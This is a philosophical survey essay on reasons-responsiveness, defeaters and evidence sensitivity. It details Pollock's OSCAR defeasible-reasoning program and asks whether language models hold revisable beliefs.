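# Reasons-responsiveness and evidence sensitivity in artificial reasoners

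## What it means to respond to reasons and evidence

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to hold conclusions because of the reasons for them, and to revise them when those reasons change. Evidence sensitivity is less demanding. It requires only that a reasoner's conclusions change when the relevant evidence changes and stay the same when it does not. Philosophers developed both ideas with people in mind, in theories of rationality, justified belief and moral responsibility. The ideas are now relevant to computer programs that read medical scans, prove theorems or run experiments, because anyone who relies on a program's conclusions has reason to care whether different evidence would have changed them.

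### Reasons, evidence and defeaters

A visitor walks into a room, sees a wall that looks red and concludes that it is red. The wall's appearance is the visitor's reason. Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, gives the common definition of a reason as a consideration that counts in favour of a response, which may be an action, an intention or, as here, a belief. Evidence is the central kind of reason for belief. De Benedetto and Peruzzi (2026) repeat the traditional definition of evidence as whatever rationally justifies someone in believing something.

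The benefits of holding a belief are not evidence for it. If someone offered the visitor a large sum for believing that the wall is green, the offer would give the visitor a motive for wanting the belief but no evidence that it is true. Schmidt, in *Should we respond correctly to our reasons?*, draws the distinction by what a reason is about. Scientific reports on the climate bear on whether humans are changing it, while the fact that someone would feel less dread if they did not believe in climate change bears only on the state of believing. Pragmatists hold that benefits can sometimes settle what a person ought to believe, and the more radical among them doubt that evidence has any authority of its own when nothing practical depends on the belief. Pragmatists and their opponents can still agree on what the evidence supports, because their dispute is about why anyone should care what it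 supports.

Now the visitor learns that a red lamp is shining on the wall. A white wall would look red under this lamp, so the wall's appearance no longer shows much about its colour. But a red wall would look red too, so the news gives the visitor no reason to think the wall is some other colour. A defeater is new information that removes or weakens the justification for a conclusion. The news of the lamp is an undercutting defeater because it breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion. If the owner had said that she painted the wall white last week, the visitor would have had a rebutting defeater, which supports the opposite conclusion. The philosopher John Pollock drew this distinction and built a program, OSCAR, to respond to both kinds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives a similar example,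 in which a superintendent explains that widgets on an assembly line look red because they are under red lights used to reveal hairline cracks.

The two kinds of defeater call for different responses. After the owner's remark, the visitor should think that the wall is white. After learning only about the lamp, the visitor should go back to whatever they would have thought about the wall without looking at it. It would be a mistake to conclude from the lamp that the wall must be white, or to go on saying that it is red. Defeaters can themselves be defeated. If the lamp turns out to have a dead bulb, the wall's appearance is again good evidence of its color, and the visitor should return to the original conclusion. A good reasoner therefore has to be able to withdraw a conclusion and later restore it.

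Higher-order evidence concerns the reasoner. Suppose that the visitor, knowing about the lamp, works out from its tint and the wall's exact shade that the paint must be cream. A friend then points out that the visitor has not slept for two days and has botched several easier calculations that afternoon. This bears on how far the visitor should trust the calculation, not on the color of the paint. If it removes the visitor's justification, philosophers call this higher-order defeat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* defines the category broadly, as evidence about a believer's rational capacities, performance or evidential situation. In the standard example, which Ye retells in *Higher-Order Evidence and Calibrationism*, a pilot rationally concludes that he can make it to Hawaii. He is then reminded that he is short of oxygen, a condition in which pilots often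 reason badly without noticing and reach the correct conclusion only half the time. Philosophers disagree about how much such news should change the original belief. The border between higher-order and undercutting defeat is also not sharp. Graf (2025), in *The No Defeater Clause*, treats the news that one has prosopagnosia, a disorder of face recognition, as an undercutting defeater for the belief that one passed a colleague on campus.

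Some defeaters are things a person does not know but should have known. Graf gives the example of an unopened letter with news of a friend's whereabouts. If the letter is on a person's own desk, it may count against their belief that the friend is in town. It is harder to fault the person for not reading a letter on a colleague's desk, and they have no access to one still at the post office. In a case from Hilary Kornblith, a young physicist pays so little attention to his critics that he never hears the objection that refutes his favored hypothesis. Kornblith thinks the physicist's belief is unjustified. Other philosophers see a professional failing that does not affect whether the belief is justified. Graf finds their reply unconvincing because the habit also damages the physicist's stock of evidence, and that seems right. The case is realistic for programs that choose which files to open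 and which experiments to run.

### Rationality as responding correctly to reasons

Errol Lord and Benjamin Kiesewetter have each written a book defending the theory that rationality consists entirely in responding correctly to the reasons one has. Part of the theory's appeal is that it explains why rationality matters. If being rational means doing and believing what one's reasons support, then those reasons are also reasons to be rational. It is harder to see why anyone should care about rationality if it requires only coherent thinking.

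Much then depends on which reasons count. Bernard Williams described someone who mistakes a glass of petrol for gin and tonic. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, consider two versions of the case. In one, a barman has brought the glass in response to an order for gin and tonic, and the liquid looks and smells right. In the other, the glass is in a mechanic's garage and smells of petrol, but the drinker still believes it is gin and tonic. In both versions, the drinker has strong reason not to drink relative to the facts, and strong reason to drink relative to their beliefs. Neither standard fits the ordinary meaning of "irrational", which applies to the drinker in the garage but not to the one in the bar, who is only unlucky. Because the two drinkers differ in their evidence, Fogal and Worsnip take evidence-relative reasons to be the best candidates for the reasons that matter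 to rationality.

Fogal and Worsnip conclude that responding to such reasons is only one of two kinds of rationality. Substantive rationality is being reasonable in light of the evidence, and structural rationality is mere coherence. For example, Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but also that he himself cannot fly, having tried several times. His belief that he is Superman goes against his evidence. His belief that he cannot fly agrees with his evidence, but it seems to add a second fault because his beliefs no longer fit together. His brother Tim believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly and that he can fly too. Tim holds two beliefs against the evidence where Tom holds one, but Tim's beliefs are at least consistent.

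Lord and Kiesewetter answer such cases by arguing that whenever someone's attitudes clash, at least one of them must lack support from the person's reasons, so incoherence is always a symptom of a failure to respond to reasons and needs no separate treatment. Fogal and Worsnip doubt this, but their reply works even if the claim is true. On Lord and Kiesewetter's theory, Tom's only fault is his belief that he is Superman, which would be a fault even if he did not also believe that he cannot fly. The theory also gives no basis for saying that Tim does better than Tom in any respect.

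The distinction between coherence and substantive rationality matters when testing a reasoner. Coherence is easier to check because it requires only the reasoner's answers, while checking substantive rationality also requires the evidence. A system could pass every consistency test and still be substantively irrational, as Tim is.

Evidence-relative reasons are hard to define, and Lord illustrates the difficulty with an example. A waiter tells Lois that her fish contains salmonella, but she eats it because a renowned food scientist has told her that salmonella is harmless. The salmonella is a decisive reason not to eat the fish, and Lois knows that it is there, but she does not seem irrational. Lord concludes that having a fact as a reason requires both knowing the fact and knowing how to use it as a reason. For Lord, knowing how to use it involves a disposition to respond to it.

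Fogal and Worsnip object that Lord's condition excuses far too many people. A flat-earther might know full well that all scientists think the earth is a sphere, yet have no disposition to believe them. On Lord's account, the flat-earther does not possess the scientists' agreement as a reason, and so makes no mistake in ignoring it. Fogal and Worsnip think this is backwards, because someone who does not respond to the evidence at all is as irrational as a person can be. Lord has suggested to them that hardly anyone lacks the disposition altogether. They reply that a conspiracy theorist who treats what scientists say as evidence for the opposite does lack it, and that such people are not hard to imagine.

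Fogal and Worsnip's own diagnosis is that Lois lacks a fact rather than a skill. The salmonella counts against eating the fish only together with the fact that salmonella is harmful, which she is in no position to know. They suggest that support for a belief or an action typically comes from clusters of facts, and that what people call "the reason" is just the fact most worth mentioning in the conversation. This explains Lois's case but raises a new difficulty. Requiring a person to be in a position to know every fact in the cluster is too demanding, because clusters can be very large. The requirement may also be too weak, because someone can know every fact in a cluster and still have been reasonably misled about what the facts add up to. Fogal and Worsnip therefore doubt that there is a simple formula. One may have to look at a person's total information and ask whether it was enough to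 make the failure to respond unreasonable.

The same problem arises when evaluating an artificial reasoner. An evaluator who finds a decisive fact in the material the system had also needs to check whether the system had the other facts that made it decisive.

### Believing for a reason

In Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, Anna and Barry have both done exceptionally well in their papers and exams, and both believe they will get an A in their epistemology course. Anna believes it because of her marks, while Barry believes it because he hopes it is true. Intuitively, Anna's belief is better, although Barry's evidence is just as good. Barry's belief fits a reason he has, but he does not hold it because of that reason.

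The basing relation is the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone actually holds it. Philosophers disagree about what it consists in, and Bondy (2017), in *Epistemic basing relation*, describes several accounts. The most obvious is that the reason causes the belief, but a reason can cause a belief without being its basis. For example, the sight of a red wall might startle a visitor into falling, and the visitor might come round from the blow convinced that the wall was red. On the doxastic account, what matters is whether the reason seems good to the believer. On the dispositional account, a belief rests on a reason if the believer would tend to revise the belief or give it up on losing the reason. Another account appeals to what people would say in defence of the belief if asked. The dispositional account is the easiest to test, because it predicts what will happen when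 the reason goes away.

Safaei argues that having the right motive is not enough for responding to a reason. Jean gives her friend a lift to work because she wants to spare her the embarrassment of arriving late for an important meeting, and this is in fact a decisive reason to give her the lift. But if Jean would have driven her even when a weightier reason counted against it, then it is partly an accident that she did the right thing. Safaei follows Lord and others in holding that competence rules out this kind of accident. On this view, someone responds to a reason when their response shows that they know how to use reasons of that kind. Safaei's examples concern action, but the same holds for a pupil who gets a sum right by a method that happens to work for those numbers. The pupil did use the figures in the question to reach the answer, but still cannot do sums of that kind.

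Competence of this kind does not require any belief about reasons, since small children respond to reasons without having the concept of one. A person can even have it while holding a mistaken belief about their reasons. Safaei imagines Katie, whose fear picks out dangerous spiders very accurately, though she does not know that it does. A scientist wrongly tells her that a certain type of spider is harmless, and she believes it. When she meets one, her fear makes her run, which is the right response. Responding well to a danger is therefore a different ability from judging or explaining it well. Some philosophers would say that Katie only tracks her reasons, and would reserve the word "responding" for agents who guide themselves by a conception of what their reasons are. The looser usage is more practical for machines, since a tester can look for competence without first deciding whether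 a program has such a conception.

### Receptivity and reactivity

A second body of work on reasons-responsiveness grew out of the question of what makes people morally responsible for their actions. Fischer and Ravizza (1998) argued that people are responsible for an action only if the process behind it is their own and responds to reasons. They divided this responsiveness into receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. For example, someone who washes their hands for the hundredth time that day under an irresistible compulsion may recognise a reason to stop but be unable to act on it, which is a failure of reactivity.

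*A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) sets out how much receptivity and reactivity Fischer and Ravizza think responsibility requires. Take a person who buys a concert ticket for $50. The process behind the purchase is receptive only if there are other possible situations in which the same kind of process operates and the person recognises a sufficient reason not to buy, such as a price of $5 million. One such situation is not enough, because a buyer who could see that $5 million is too much but not that $6 million is too much would not properly understand prices. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require that the situations form an understandable pattern. For reactivity, they require only one possible situation in which the person recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason. They argue that a process that can react to one reason can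 react to any, a claim that many commentators have rejected.

Todd and Tognazzini also object to the account of receptivity. In their example, Tony recognises everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except for one person's, to which he is blind. His overall pattern is very regular, but when he slaps that person it seems unfair to blame him, because he could not have seen the reason against it. Their argument is about blame, but the case also shows that a reasoner can respond well to a wide range of reasons and still be unable to respond to the one that matters at the moment. Good average performance therefore does not establish that a reasoner can respond to the relevant reason in a particular case.

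McHugh's *Attitudinal Control* applies the two capacities to belief. On this account, people are responsible for a belief only if the process that forms or sustains it is their own and is both receptive and reactive to evidence. People with paranoid delusions fail at receptivity because they explain away whatever anyone tells them and cannot recognise the evidence against their beliefs. People with an alienated belief, such as a prejudice they sincerely disown but still hold, fail at reactivity because they see that the reasons are against the belief but do not give it up. A program can fail in either way too. It may treat a result that refutes its hypothesis like any other result, or it may explicitly state that the result refutes the hypothesis and then report the hypothesis as confirmed.

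*The Reasons-Responsiveness Account of Doxastic Responsibility and the Basing Relation* (Meylan 2019) argues that the two capacities are not sufficient for responsibility. McHugh holds that someone wholly closed to the evidence is not responsible for the resulting belief, while Fogal and Worsnip hold that such a person is as irrational as can be. These claims can both be true, because blaming a believer is different from assessing a belief. For machines, assessing the belief is more pressing, because a system's inability to take account of some evidence gives us no reason to trust its conclusion, even though it may excuse the system.

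### What a single answer cannot show

Receptivity and reactivity are dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. They concern what a reasoner would do in situations that may never come about, so one correct answer cannot establish them. Suppose three people look at a red wall and say "red". One is going by how it looks, another thinks that all walls are red, and the third was daydreaming and guessed. All three are right, but their answers would begin to differ under a green lamp or in front of a blue wall.

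A counterfactual test runs the same system on versions of a problem that differ only in the evidence, and compares the answers. Such a test is never perfectly controlled with people, because seeing one version can affect how they answer the next. Machines are easier to study in this respect, since a tester can restart a program from exactly the same state as often as necessary. However, no series of tests covers every case, and philosophers have long pointed out that a large enough table of stored answers could pass any series fixed in advance.

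Three demands on a reasoner come out of all this:

- **Change.** When the relevant evidence changes, the conclusion changes with it, in the right direction and by roughly the right amount.
- **Stability.** When something changes that has no bearing on the question, such as the wording or the mood of the person asking, the conclusion stays where it was.
- **Connection.** The reasons that support the conclusion are the reasons that produced it.

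A reasoner that never revises anything is perfectly stable, and one that gives way to every remark will change when the evidence does, so a test of either stability or change means little without a test of the other. Connection is harder to establish. If Barry would still expect an A after a term of failed exams, a test of change will show that his belief doesn't respond to the evidence. But if his hopes happen to rise and fall with his marks, his beliefs will follow the evidence as closely as Anna's do. The difference will show only if we examine how he arrives at his beliefs or find a case in which his hopes and marks diverge. In artificial reasoners, the usual concern is pattern matching, which means producing an answer because it resembles training examples, regardless of whether the reasons hold in the case at hand.

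### How a language model produces text

Most of the artificial reasoners that people now argue about are language models, programs that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model contains a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers set by training it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Further training favours answers that people or automatic checks have marked as good. After training, the parameters ordinarily stay fixed. When someone asks a question, the model receives a context, which is all the text in front of it, including its instructions, the question, any documents or experimental results, and whatever it has written so far. It uses the context and the parameters to compute a probability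 for every possible next token. The program then picks one, usually with some element of chance, and adds it to the context before the next step. Many recent models write out a long stretch of working before they give an answer. Evidence can therefore affect an answer either by shaping the parameters during training or by appearing in the context. For example, if the context says that a wall looks red, adding that a red lamp is shining on it can change the probability of the answer "red" without changing the parameters.

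## OSCAR, a program built to respond to defeaters

John Pollock, a philosopher at the University of Arizona who died in 2009, built OSCAR by writing down the kinds of reason that he thought justify a belief, along with what defeats each of them, and programming a computer to apply them. A language model, by contrast, picks up its habits of inference from training. Pollock wanted OSCAR to meet much the same ideal that the last section described, and anyone can inspect how the program reaches a conclusion.

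### Why Pollock wrote a program

Pollock first distinguished rebutting from undercutting defeat in a 1970 paper. Prakken and Horty report in *An appreciation of John Pollock's work on the computational study of argument* that by 1979 he had a formal theory of defeasible reasoning, or reasoning whose conclusions can later be defeated. He didn't publish it until 1987 because he had assumed no one would be interested. He then turned the theory into software, writing most of the code himself.

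Pollock's motive was philosophical. In a passage reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project*, he holds that a theory of rationality can be correct only if someone could implement it, and that many popular theories fail this condition. In *OSCAR*, Pollock (2007) makes a similar criticism of planning systems that assume a known probability for every combination of relevant facts. A problem with only 300 simple propositions would require about 10<sup>90</sup> independent probabilities, more than the number of elementary particles in the universe. No person or machine could reason like that, so on Pollock's view rationality cannot require it.

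Running the theory as a program also settled what it implies about a given example, as Pollock points out in *Perceiving and Reasoning About a Changing World*. Because an incorrect theory can also be run, Pollock tested whether his was right by comparing its results with people's intuitions about particular cases, and he revised it several times when the two differed.

### Reasons written as schemas

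OSCAR reasons with schemas, which are general patterns of inference. Each has premises, a conclusion and a strength between 0 and 1. Deductive schemas guarantee their conclusions, while defeasible ones only create a presumption in their favour.

Under the schema for perception, if something appears to be so at a certain time, that is a defeasible reason to believe it was so at that time. Without the reference to time, a traffic light that looks red now and green a minute later would produce two contradictory conclusions. Another schema carries conclusions forward in time. For example, someone who looks from a clock tower to a wristwatch to compare them has to assume that the tower's hands have barely moved in the meantime. Pollock also formalised a reason based on memory.

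In a statistical syllogism, the reasoner infers "this is a G" from "most Fs are Gs" and "this is an F". If the probability that an F is a G is *r*, the strength of the reason is 2(*r* − 0.5), so a probability of 0.9 gives a strength of 0.8 and a probability of 0.5 gives a strength of 0. The reasoner reaches generalisations like "most Fs are Gs" by induction from observed samples to whole populations. Pollock had a theory of induction, but in *The Theoretical Basis*, his chapter on how OSCAR works, he lists implementing it as future work.

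Each defeasible schema also needs its own undercutting defeaters, which Pollock often found the hardest part to get right. The perception schema has a defeater for circumstances in which perception is less reliable than usual. Suppose the schema has a strength of 0.9, which corresponds to being right 95 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent of the walls that look red under a certain lamp are red. Learning about the lamp undercuts the inference at its normal strength, but a companion schema still supports the conclusion that the wall is red, with a strength of about 0.2. If 50 per cent or fewer of the walls that look red under the lamp are red, the wall's appearance gives no support for that conclusion.

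### The inference graph

OSCAR keeps its reasoning in a graph. The nodes are premises and conclusions. Inference links connect each conclusion to the nodes it came from, and defeat links connect each defeater to the conclusion it attacks. The program repeats two operations: it draws a conclusion, and then it recomputes which nodes are defeated. In straightforward cases it needs only three rules:

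1. A premise that nothing attacks is undefeated.
2. A conclusion is undefeated if everything it came from is undefeated and every node attacking it is defeated.
3. A conclusion is defeated if anything it came from is defeated or any node attacking it is undefeated.

Under what Pollock calls the weakest-link principle, an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise or reason. A defeater has an effect only if it is at least as strong as its target.

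Suppose an operator enters that a wall looks red. (Pollock counted an operator's typing as a form of perception.) The program infers that the wall is red and has no defeater for this conclusion. The operator then enters the caretaker's statement that a red lamp is shining on the wall. Caretakers are usually right about this, so the program infers by the statistical syllogism that the lamp is on. From this and a general fact about red light, it infers that the wall's look does not guarantee its colour. That is an undercutting defeater, so the program adds a defeat link from it to "the wall is red", which is then defeated under the third rule. The program does not conclude that the wall is some other colour.

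Finally, the operator tells OSCAR that this caretaker is usually wrong about lamps. This undercuts the inference from the caretaker's statement to "the lamp is on". That conclusion is now defeated, and so is the defeater that came from it. By the second rule, "the wall is red" is undefeated again.

| Node | Wall seen | Lamp reported | Report discredited |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wall looks red | undefeated | undefeated | undefeated |
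| The wall is red | undefeated | defeated | undefeated |
| The caretaker says that a red lamp is on | | undefeated | undefeated |
| A red lamp is on | | undefeated | defeated |
| The wall's look does not guarantee its colour | | undefeated | defeated |
| The caretaker is usually wrong about lamps | | | undefeated |

Philosophers call this reinstatement. The program does not have to work out the first argument again, because the argument stayed in the graph and only its status changed. The first illustration in Pollock's *OSCAR*, a longer account of the architecture, is a graph of the same shape.

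The program keeps reasoning from conclusions that are currently defeated, which Pollock showed is necessary. In two long arguments, the last step of each may defeat an early step of the other. If the program stopped developing an argument as soon as something defeated it, finishing either argument would prevent it from finishing the other, and it would accept whichever conclusion it reached first.

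### Two witnesses who disagree

Jones comes into a windowless room and tells the people there that it is raining. Smith, who is just as reliable, comes in and tells them that it is not. Each conclusion attacks the other, so the program cannot apply the three rules: it would have to settle the status of each conclusion before it could settle the status of the other.

Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, solves this by considering every labelling of the graph that obeys the rules. Here there are two. In one, Jones's conclusion is undefeated and Smith's is defeated, and in the other the statuses are reversed. A conclusion counts as undefeated overall only if it is undefeated in every labelling. Neither conclusion meets this condition, so the program accepts neither. Pollock called this collective defeat.

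Some AI researchers preferred what they called credulous reasoners, which pick one of the tied conclusions at random. Pollock thought they were confusing belief with action. People who cannot decide between two equally good picnic sites should choose one. But a doctor with equally good evidence for two diseases should not settle on one at random, because treating the wrong disease may do more harm than waiting. A reasoner that breaks ties in its beliefs by chance cannot tell these situations apart, because it no longer records that the question is undecided.

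Collective defeat also affects conclusions further along the graph. Suppose the caretaker says the red lamp is on and an equally reliable electrician says it is off. "The lamp is on" is defeated, as it was when the caretaker turned out to be unreliable, but this time the program does not return to the conclusion that the wall is red. That conclusion would have to be undefeated in both labellings, and it is defeated in the one where the lamp is on. Pollock calls such nodes provisionally defeated, and says they can still cause other nodes to be defeated. The result is intuitively right, because someone who has no idea whether a red lamp is shining on a wall should not trust the way it looks.

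Pollock developed the method after his earlier theory failed on a puzzle about lotteries. Someone reads in a newspaper about a fair lottery with a million tickets. Each ticket is almost certain to lose, so the reader has a defeasible reason to believe that it will lose. Together these conclusions imply that no ticket will win, which contradicts the newspaper's description. Under Pollock's 1987 rules, the reader should stop believing the newspaper, which is absurd. Under the 1994 rules there are a million labellings, and in each of them a different ticket wins. "No ticket will win" is defeated in all of them, so the reader can keep believing the newspaper. The conclusions that individual tickets will lose defeat one another, but the program can still accept that each ticket is very unlikely to win.

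The 1994 rules also had a flaw, which Prakken and Horty illustrate with witnesses in court. Albert and Bob each call the other unreliable, and Donald contradicts Albert about whether the suspect hit the victim. The rules support believing neither Albert nor Donald about the suspect. But if Albert accuses Bob, Bob accuses Carole and Carole accuses Albert, the same rules support believing Donald. Pollock came to think that whether such a circle has an odd or even number of accusers should make no difference, and he revised the theory again in 2009. Trevor Bench-Capon, another researcher in the field, does not agree that the revision was needed. He regards the odd circles as paradoxes and the even ones as dilemmas, which may deserve different treatment.

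### Why the program is never finished

OSCAR has to draw conclusions before it has ruled out every defeater, then carry on reasoning and be prepared to withdraw them. In first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", no procedure can always determine whether there is an argument for a given conclusion, including a defeater. A reasoner that waited to rule out every defeater might therefore wait forever. By contrast, a program that proves theorems in ordinary logic can list the consequences of its premises one by one and never has to withdraw any.

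Pollock calls a conclusion justified if it is undefeated in the graph as it stands, and warranted if it would be undefeated once every possible argument had been added. Ideally a reasoner would produce all the warranted conclusions and no others. David Israel and Raymond Reiter observed in 1980 that no mechanical procedure can do this in general, and Pollock later gave a more formal proof. He proposed a weaker requirement with two parts:

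- If a conclusion is warranted, the reasoner eventually reaches a stage where the conclusion is justified and stays justified.
- If a conclusion is not warranted, the reasoner eventually reaches a stage where it is unjustified and stays that way.

Pollock called the requirement d.e.-adequacy, from "defeasible enumeration". In *The Theoretical Basis* he writes "i.d.e.-adequacy", because the requirement covers only the questions the reasoner is interested in. He proved that a reasoner with OSCAR's structure meets the requirement, given some assumptions about its reasons and its deductive abilities.

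The reasoner has no way to tell when a conclusion has reached its final status. Pollock's answer is to accept conclusions until they are defeated, and to act on those that are undefeated when the time comes to act. OSCAR also requires stronger answers to more important questions. It counts an answer as adequate only if the answer's strength is at least as great as the program's degree of interest in the question.

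Pollock describes this kind of reasoning as doubly defeasible. New information can overturn a conclusion, and so can further thought about the information already in hand, as when a detective who has had all the clues for a week sees how they fit together. A wrong answer is therefore harder to interpret, because the reasoner may have bad reasons or may not have reasoned far enough. D.e.-adequacy sets no deadline, so it offers limited assurance to anyone who needs to rely on an answer now.

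### Whether undercutting depends on beliefs about oneself

Pollock defines an undercutting defeater as a reason to deny that the premise would not be true unless the conclusion were true. Sturgeon, in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar*, argues that this misdescribes how undercutting works. His best-known example is a milk taster, described here in the tidier version from McGrath (2021), *Undercutting Defeat*. The taster thinks she judges milk by its taste, but she goes entirely by smell. She concludes that a batch is fine, then receives misleading information that she is hallucinating the smell. She now has a reason to deny that the milk would smell this way only if it were fine, so on Pollock's definition her reason for thinking it fine is undercut. But as far as she knows, smell has nothing to do with her judgement, and Sturgeon thinks she can rationally stick to that judgement.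 If she had known that she was going by smell, she would have had to give it up.

Sturgeon concludes that undercutting defeaters work only together with a belief about what one's own belief is based on, while rebutting defeaters work by themselves. He thinks this has gone largely unnoticed because people who form a view by looking at something are routinely aware that they formed it by looking.

McGrath defends Pollock on beliefs that come from inference. Suppose a pollster finds that 87 per cent of 1,000 Texans say they will vote Republican, and she infers that roughly 87 per cent of all Texans will. She then learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. She should drop the conclusion even if she has never thought about what her belief is based on, because she now has reason to doubt that her premise supports it.

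However, McGrath agrees with Sturgeon about beliefs that come directly from experience. The only kind of defeat like undercutting that he allows for them is when the believer gets a reason to think the belief was unreliably formed, which he classes as higher-order defeat. If the belief that the wall is red comes directly from experience, then the red lamp can defeat it only through the believer's thoughts about their own mind, even though the lamp's presence is a fact about the room. McGrath finds this implausible and suggests that people infer that the wall is red from the fact that it looks red, which he takes to be a fact about the wall.

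Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects Sturgeon's objection altogether. If equally strong opposing evidence can defeat a belief even when the believer has no view about how strong that evidence is, he sees no reason to demand more of undercutting. Hofmann, in *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, argues that the need to handle undercutting defeaters does not show that only thinkers with the concept of a belief can respond to reasons.

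OSCAR's perception schema goes directly from an appearance to a conclusion about the world. Pollock thought that forming beliefs about the appearances themselves would usually waste effort. Sturgeon's objection therefore applies to the schema, by McGrath's distinction. I still would not count the objection as a defect in the program, which is easiest to see from what goes wrong for the milk taster.

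The taster is mistaken about what her belief is based on. OSCAR cannot make that mistake, because its inference links record where each conclusion came from, and a defeat link targets the inference the program actually made. McGrath grants that an ideal reasoner would know the sources of its beliefs, and OSCAR is ideal in this respect. A machine without such a record could make the same mistake as the taster.

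### What people had to write in

Of the three demands in the last section, OSCAR most fully meets the demand for connection. It computes the status of every conclusion from the reasons in its graph, rather than composing those reasons afterwards as an explanation. It also withdraws and restores conclusions when it should, and a remark that matches none of its schemas has no effect on its conclusions.

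OSCAR does less well at changing its conclusions by the right amount. In the 1990s version, a defeater slightly weaker than its target has no effect. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, abandoned this rule and argued that a weak defeater should still lower the strength of a conclusion, as it does in the probabilistic treatments covered in a later section. By 2007 he had still not built the change into OSCAR.

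The larger limitation is that people had to supply the reasons. Programmers wrote the schemas, set their strengths and entered the background facts about lamps and caretakers. They also had to decide what was relevant, which is difficult. Pollock gives the example of someone born in the first second of the twentieth century. Their date of birth has no bearing on whether things that look red to them are red, whereas wearing rose-coloured glasses does. But the person also belongs to the group of people who were either born in that second or are wearing rose-coloured glasses. Nearly everyone in this group is wearing the glasses, so in this group looking red is poor evidence of being red. Unless something excludes such artificial groups, the person's date of birth will defeat their judgements about colour. Pollock's schema excludes them by requiring that the circumstances be "projectible", but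 he concedes that this term mostly just names the problem. OSCAR can therefore disregard irrelevant facts only because its programmers have already separated them from the relevant ones.

Within these limits the program worked. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it solves one of the harder exercises from a logic textbook in less than a tenth of a second. According to the same article, OSCAR had only elementary logic, with no apparent means of handling notions such as necessity or belief, and Pollock had tried it only on fairly simple paradoxes. Development stopped after his death until Kevin O'Neill revived the program. Pollock's ideas have had more influence than his software. Prakken and Horty call him a founding father of the computational study of argument, and some of the benchmarks in a later section come from this tradition.

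OSCAR also had no way to interpret situations that nobody had encoded for it. When the caretaker mentioned a lamp, someone had to translate the remark into a logical formula and specify how far caretakers should be trusted. If the setting sun reddened the wall and nobody had entered anything about sunsets, the program would still conclude that the wall was red. It responded reliably to every reason it could recognise, but those were only the kinds that someone had included. Pollock hoped that such a reasoner would eventually use induction to learn when its senses mislead it, as people learn that coloured light can mislead them. To do that, it would need many observations in a usable form and a way to tell which patterns in them were worth projecting to new cases.

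## Whether language models have beliefs that evidence could change

When an operator told OSCAR about the red lamp, anyone could check its graph to see what happened to the belief about the wall. A language model has no obvious counterpart to that graph. If it first writes that the wall is red and then, after being told about the lamp, writes that the wall may be white, the change in its text does not by itself show whether a belief has changed.

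Whether language models have beliefs matters because norms for revising beliefs apply only to things that have them. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes being irrational from being arational. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they fall short of standards that apply to them, while a toaster is arational because those standards don't apply to it. If language models are like toasters in this respect, a model that ignores a defeater is not reasoning badly, though it may be a poor product.

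### What a belief must be able to do

Helton (2020) argues in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It* that a state must be revisable to be a belief. Someone who believes a claim and then gets strong, undefeated evidence against it rationally ought to revise the belief. But nobody can have this kind of obligation without being able to meet it, so anyone who has a belief must be able to revise it when such evidence arrives.

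Helton accepts the surprising consequence that a person can sincerely assert a view, act on it and reason from it without believing it. Sheryl, for example, has good evidence that her local farmers' market is on Fridays, but then a small brain lesion leaves her unable to give up that one view. She sees flyers for the new Sunday market, hears about it from friends and even comes across it by accident one Sunday, yet she still turns up every Friday. Sheryl sincerely asserts her view, acts on it and reasons from it, but Helton holds that her state must be something other than belief, such as an assumption or a pretence.

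The ability Helton means depends on the psychological mechanisms and skills a person has now. Someone who knows no Mandarin doesn't count as able to read it just because they could take a course or might once guess the right translation. The same restrictions make sense for language models. Retraining a model on corrected text is like sending a person on a course, so it does not show that the earlier model could revise anything. And because programs usually pick tokens partly at random, a revised answer that appears once in a hundred runs may be a fluke. The relevant ability is to change an answer reliably when the evidence appears in the context.

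Flores, in *Why Think that Belief is Evidence-Responsive?*, defends a similar condition but rejects Helton's argument for it. Flores thinks that animals have beliefs, but that it makes no sense to say a bee ought to revise its beliefs or to blame it if it doesn't. Flores's own argument starts from what people use the concept of belief for. One use is to pick out attitudes that we can hope to change by offering evidence, so Flores concludes that a believer must have the capacity to update rationally on evidence.

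The capacity to respond to evidence can be present and still fail to operate, because distraction, social pressure or a wish to keep the belief may mask it. Flores applies this to clinical delusions, which are notoriously resistant to evidence. Patients often work hard to avoid counter-evidence, which would be pointless if it could not change their minds. In successful cognitive behavioural therapy, they respond to counter-evidence and give up the delusion. Flores therefore counts delusions as beliefs, but does not count states as rigid as Sheryl's.

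On either view, a model does not believe a claim if it would repeat the claim whatever evidence it received. However, a model that repeatedly refuses to revise a claim may still be able to respond to evidence, because something may be masking that capacity. For example, if the context contains an instruction to defend a position, a tester would have to remove the instruction and try again.

Helton's condition concerns only whether a believer can revise when strong counter-evidence arrives. A model that gives way to every objection is a harder case for this condition, because it will also give way to strong counter-evidence. Flores's account handles the case better because it distinguishes offering evidence from applying pressure, and requires a capacity to update *rationally*. Flores describes caterpillars that climb trees by following the light. They may seem to respond to evidence about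 which way is up, but if someone puts a lamp at the foot of the tree, they climb down and starve. A model that adopts whatever the last speaker said is like these caterpillars, unless it updates properly once nobody is pressing it.

### Training for truth and the strength of belief

Hofweber and colleagues propose a different condition, that a belief is supposed to be true. A person who imagines being the head chef of a French restaurant has made no mistake if they aren't one, but a belief that they are would be defective simply because it is false. A model that has only learned to predict text has internal states that are supposed to get the next token's probability right. If a false representation of the world helped with this, it would not be defective. So by this condition the model's states are not beliefs, even if they represent the world.

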